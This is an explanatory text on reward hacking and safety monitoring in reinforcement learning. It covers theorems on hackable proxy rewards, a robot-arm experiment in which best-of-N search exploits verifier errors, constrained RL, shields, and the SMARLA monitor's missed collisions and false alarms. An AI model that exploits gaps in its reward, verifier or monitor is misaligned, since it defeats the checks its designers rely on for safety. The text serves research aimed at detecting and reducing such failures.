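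Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because the same result holds for any set that includes every small variation on some policy. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some proxy that is neither identical to the true reward nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition missing from that theorem and extends the analysis to errors in a simulator. Over large sets of policies, an inaccurate simulator will almost always reverse the order of some pair, even when the reward is perfect. The paper finds no matching guarantee for simulators on finite lists.

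These theorems show that a bad pair of policies exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts policies that no learning algorithm is likely to reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition rules out every proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee that covers only the best policy under a repaired reward and a reference policy. The repaired reward and the true reward never rank these two policies in opposite orders.

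Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then collapsed. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise further.

### Accepted and missed violations in a robot arm

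A November 2026 experiment by Khattar, Liu and colleagues, reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, separates violations that a scoring rule tolerates from those it fails to detect. It used a simulated robot arm that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the robot proposes up to 75 short movements. A verifier, a second copy of the simulator, predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the movement with the best score. The score weights safety and progress equally.

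Khattar and colleagues define an accepted unsafe choice as one where the verifier predicts a violation but the progress score outweighs it. Their formula subtracts 0.1 from the total for a violation in one of the five predicted steps and adds 0.2 for newly grasping the target object. The robot can therefore pick up the object even when the verifier predicts that doing so will break a rule. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, but the movement causes one.

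Ranking safety first removes the accepted unsafe choices but not the missed ones. To count the missed ones, Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier's predicted object positions, discarded every movement that it predicted to be unsafe, and selected the remaining movement with the most progress. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. With more candidates, at least one was more likely to look safe only because of an error. Part of the rise may have occurred because the count for five candidates leaves out 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe.

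Across 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, searching 75 candidates instead of one still slightly lowered the share of episodes with a violation, from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With a perfect verifier, the share fell to 4.5 per cent. The errors therefore cancelled most of the benefit of searching, and on some tasks they made the robot less safe. On a task that involved placing a banana, violations rose from four episodes in ten to eight in ten, although Khattar and colleagues picked out that task after seeing the results.

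Choosing at random among high-scoring movements helped modestly with some errors. Recalculating the weights was less reliable. For errors in object position, the weights that produced the best average score gave safety a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent.

### Limits and rules outside the reward

Constrained reinforcement learning gives violations their own total, called the cost, and sets a limit on it:

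maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

Many algorithms do this by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. They raise the weight when the average cost is above the limit and lower it when it is below. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations instead of guessing a penalty.

In the highway example without a proximity penalty, suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and collisions are left out of the reward. Passing closely returns 10 with a 2 per cent risk of collision, and following returns 8.33 with no risk. If the risk is limited to 0.5 per cent, the best policy passes closely a random quarter of the time, for an average return of 8.75. A fixed weighted sum of reward and cost would not single out this mixture, because it either favours always passing, favours always following, or ranks the two equally. Skalse and Abate prove that neither this kind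 of constraint nor safety-first ranking can generally be expressed as a single Markov reward.

The mixture also shows a problem with an average limit, which is that the car uses up its allowance of collisions. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals break the independence condition. Suppose, for example, that the limit is an average of 0.1 violations per drive. A policy with progress of 5 and 0.1 violations is acceptable, while one with progress of 10 and 0.2 violations is not. If both policies now keep the car parked on half of all days, their averages fall to 0.05 and 0.1 violations. Both are then acceptable, and the more dangerous policy ranks higher because it makes more progress. A designer can reduce this problem by setting limits for each drive or each type of road.

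A rule check compares the car's behaviour with a written rule and returns a pass or a fail, so no amount of progress can make up for a violation. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Temporal logic can directly express a rule such as "do not enter the junction until the car has stopped". Zolfagharian and colleagues describe several systems that apply rules while an agent is running. One kind, called a shield, works out which states the agent could soon reach and blocks actions that are too dangerous.

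Rule checks still depend on perception. A car that fails to recognise a school bus will pass its own check for stopping behind one. A shield also needs a model of what will happen next, and if it acts too late, there may be no safe action left.

### Predicting violations with SMARLA

SMARLA, the monitor that Zolfagharian and colleagues built after STARLA, learns from past episodes that testers have labelled safe or unsafe. It doesn't need a written rule or a model of the road while it runs. Like STARLA, it groups states by their Q-values and gives a random forest the list of groups that have occurred. SMARLA updates its prediction at every step of an episode in progress, whereas STARLA's predictor scores complete episodes.

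Each tree in the forest estimates the probability of a violation. SMARLA averages these estimates and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval from how much they vary. The main version raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval passes 50 per cent, which gives earlier warnings but more false alarms than waiting for the average to pass that threshold.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks. In the highway task, the agent drove on a three-lane road for up to 30 steps. It earned reward for speed and for keeping right, and received a penalty for collisions.

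| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps of warning | Shortest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

On the highway, SMARLA missed 19 collisions, and 46 of its 86 alarms were false. Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall of about 97 per cent by step 15, but these averages give most weight to the safe episodes, which made up 94 per cent of the test. Raising an alarm only when the lower end of the interval passed 50 per cent removed just eight of the false alarms.

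If the simulator used its default of one decision per second, the average warning was about three seconds. In that time, the car in the earlier examples could slow from 30 m/s to match a truck travelling at 20 m/s, but it could not stop for a stationary truck, because stopping takes almost four seconds. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode continue after an alarm, so the experiment does not show how many collisions responding to the alarms would have prevented.

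SMARLA also depends on the reward more than a rule check does. Its labels come from safety requirements, but its inputs are estimates of reward. In Cart-Pole, the reward has no term for running off the track, yet SMARLA predicted every such violation. That may be because running off the track ends the episode, so the agent loses future reward and the Q-values near the edge are lower. Under the highway formula, the agent loses no reward by running a stop sign on an empty road. If it has learned to ignore signs, its Q-values may be the same with or without one, and SMARLA would then put both situations in the same group.

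A different reward could separate them, but SMARLA would still need examples of the fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot learn from faults nobody has observed, although grouping similar states helps it recognise variations on known ones. When a new group of states appears, the monitor can stop the agent or ignore the group. They chose to ignore it because new groups were few in their tests, but either choice could be dangerous on a real motorway.

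### Whether a test oracle knows any more

A test oracle, the check that passes or fails an episode, also depends on a list of requirements. If no requirement covers floodwater, the oracle will pass an episode in which the car drives into it. Under Zolfagharian and colleagues' definition, a danger that no requirement covers is not a functional fault.

A designer could even turn the oracle into a reward by subtracting a fixed amount at the end of every episode that the oracle marks as a failure. With enough memory in the state, this reward would penalise exactly the faults that the oracle detects. So the objection is right that an oracle doesn't inherently capture what people want any better than a reward does.

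The oracle still avoids some of the reward's other problems. It does not have to weigh a violation against progress, and it can examine the whole recording of a drive, including what happened after the car made its decision. In a simulator, it can use facts that the car's sensors missed. The agent also does not train on the oracle's verdicts, so training puts less pressure on the agent to find gaps in them.

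That last advantage weakens if developers keep revising a car until it passes the same tests. Choosing the best of 75 versions with a flawed oracle may favour a version whose faults the oracle misses, much like choosing the best of 75 movements with a flawed verifier. Developers can reduce this risk by holding back some tests until they have finished revising the car.

An oracle is also easier to correct than a reward function. After an incident with a school bus, someone can write a new rule and apply it to thousands of stored drives without choosing a weight or retraining the car. This works only if the recordings show whether the bus's red lights were flashing.
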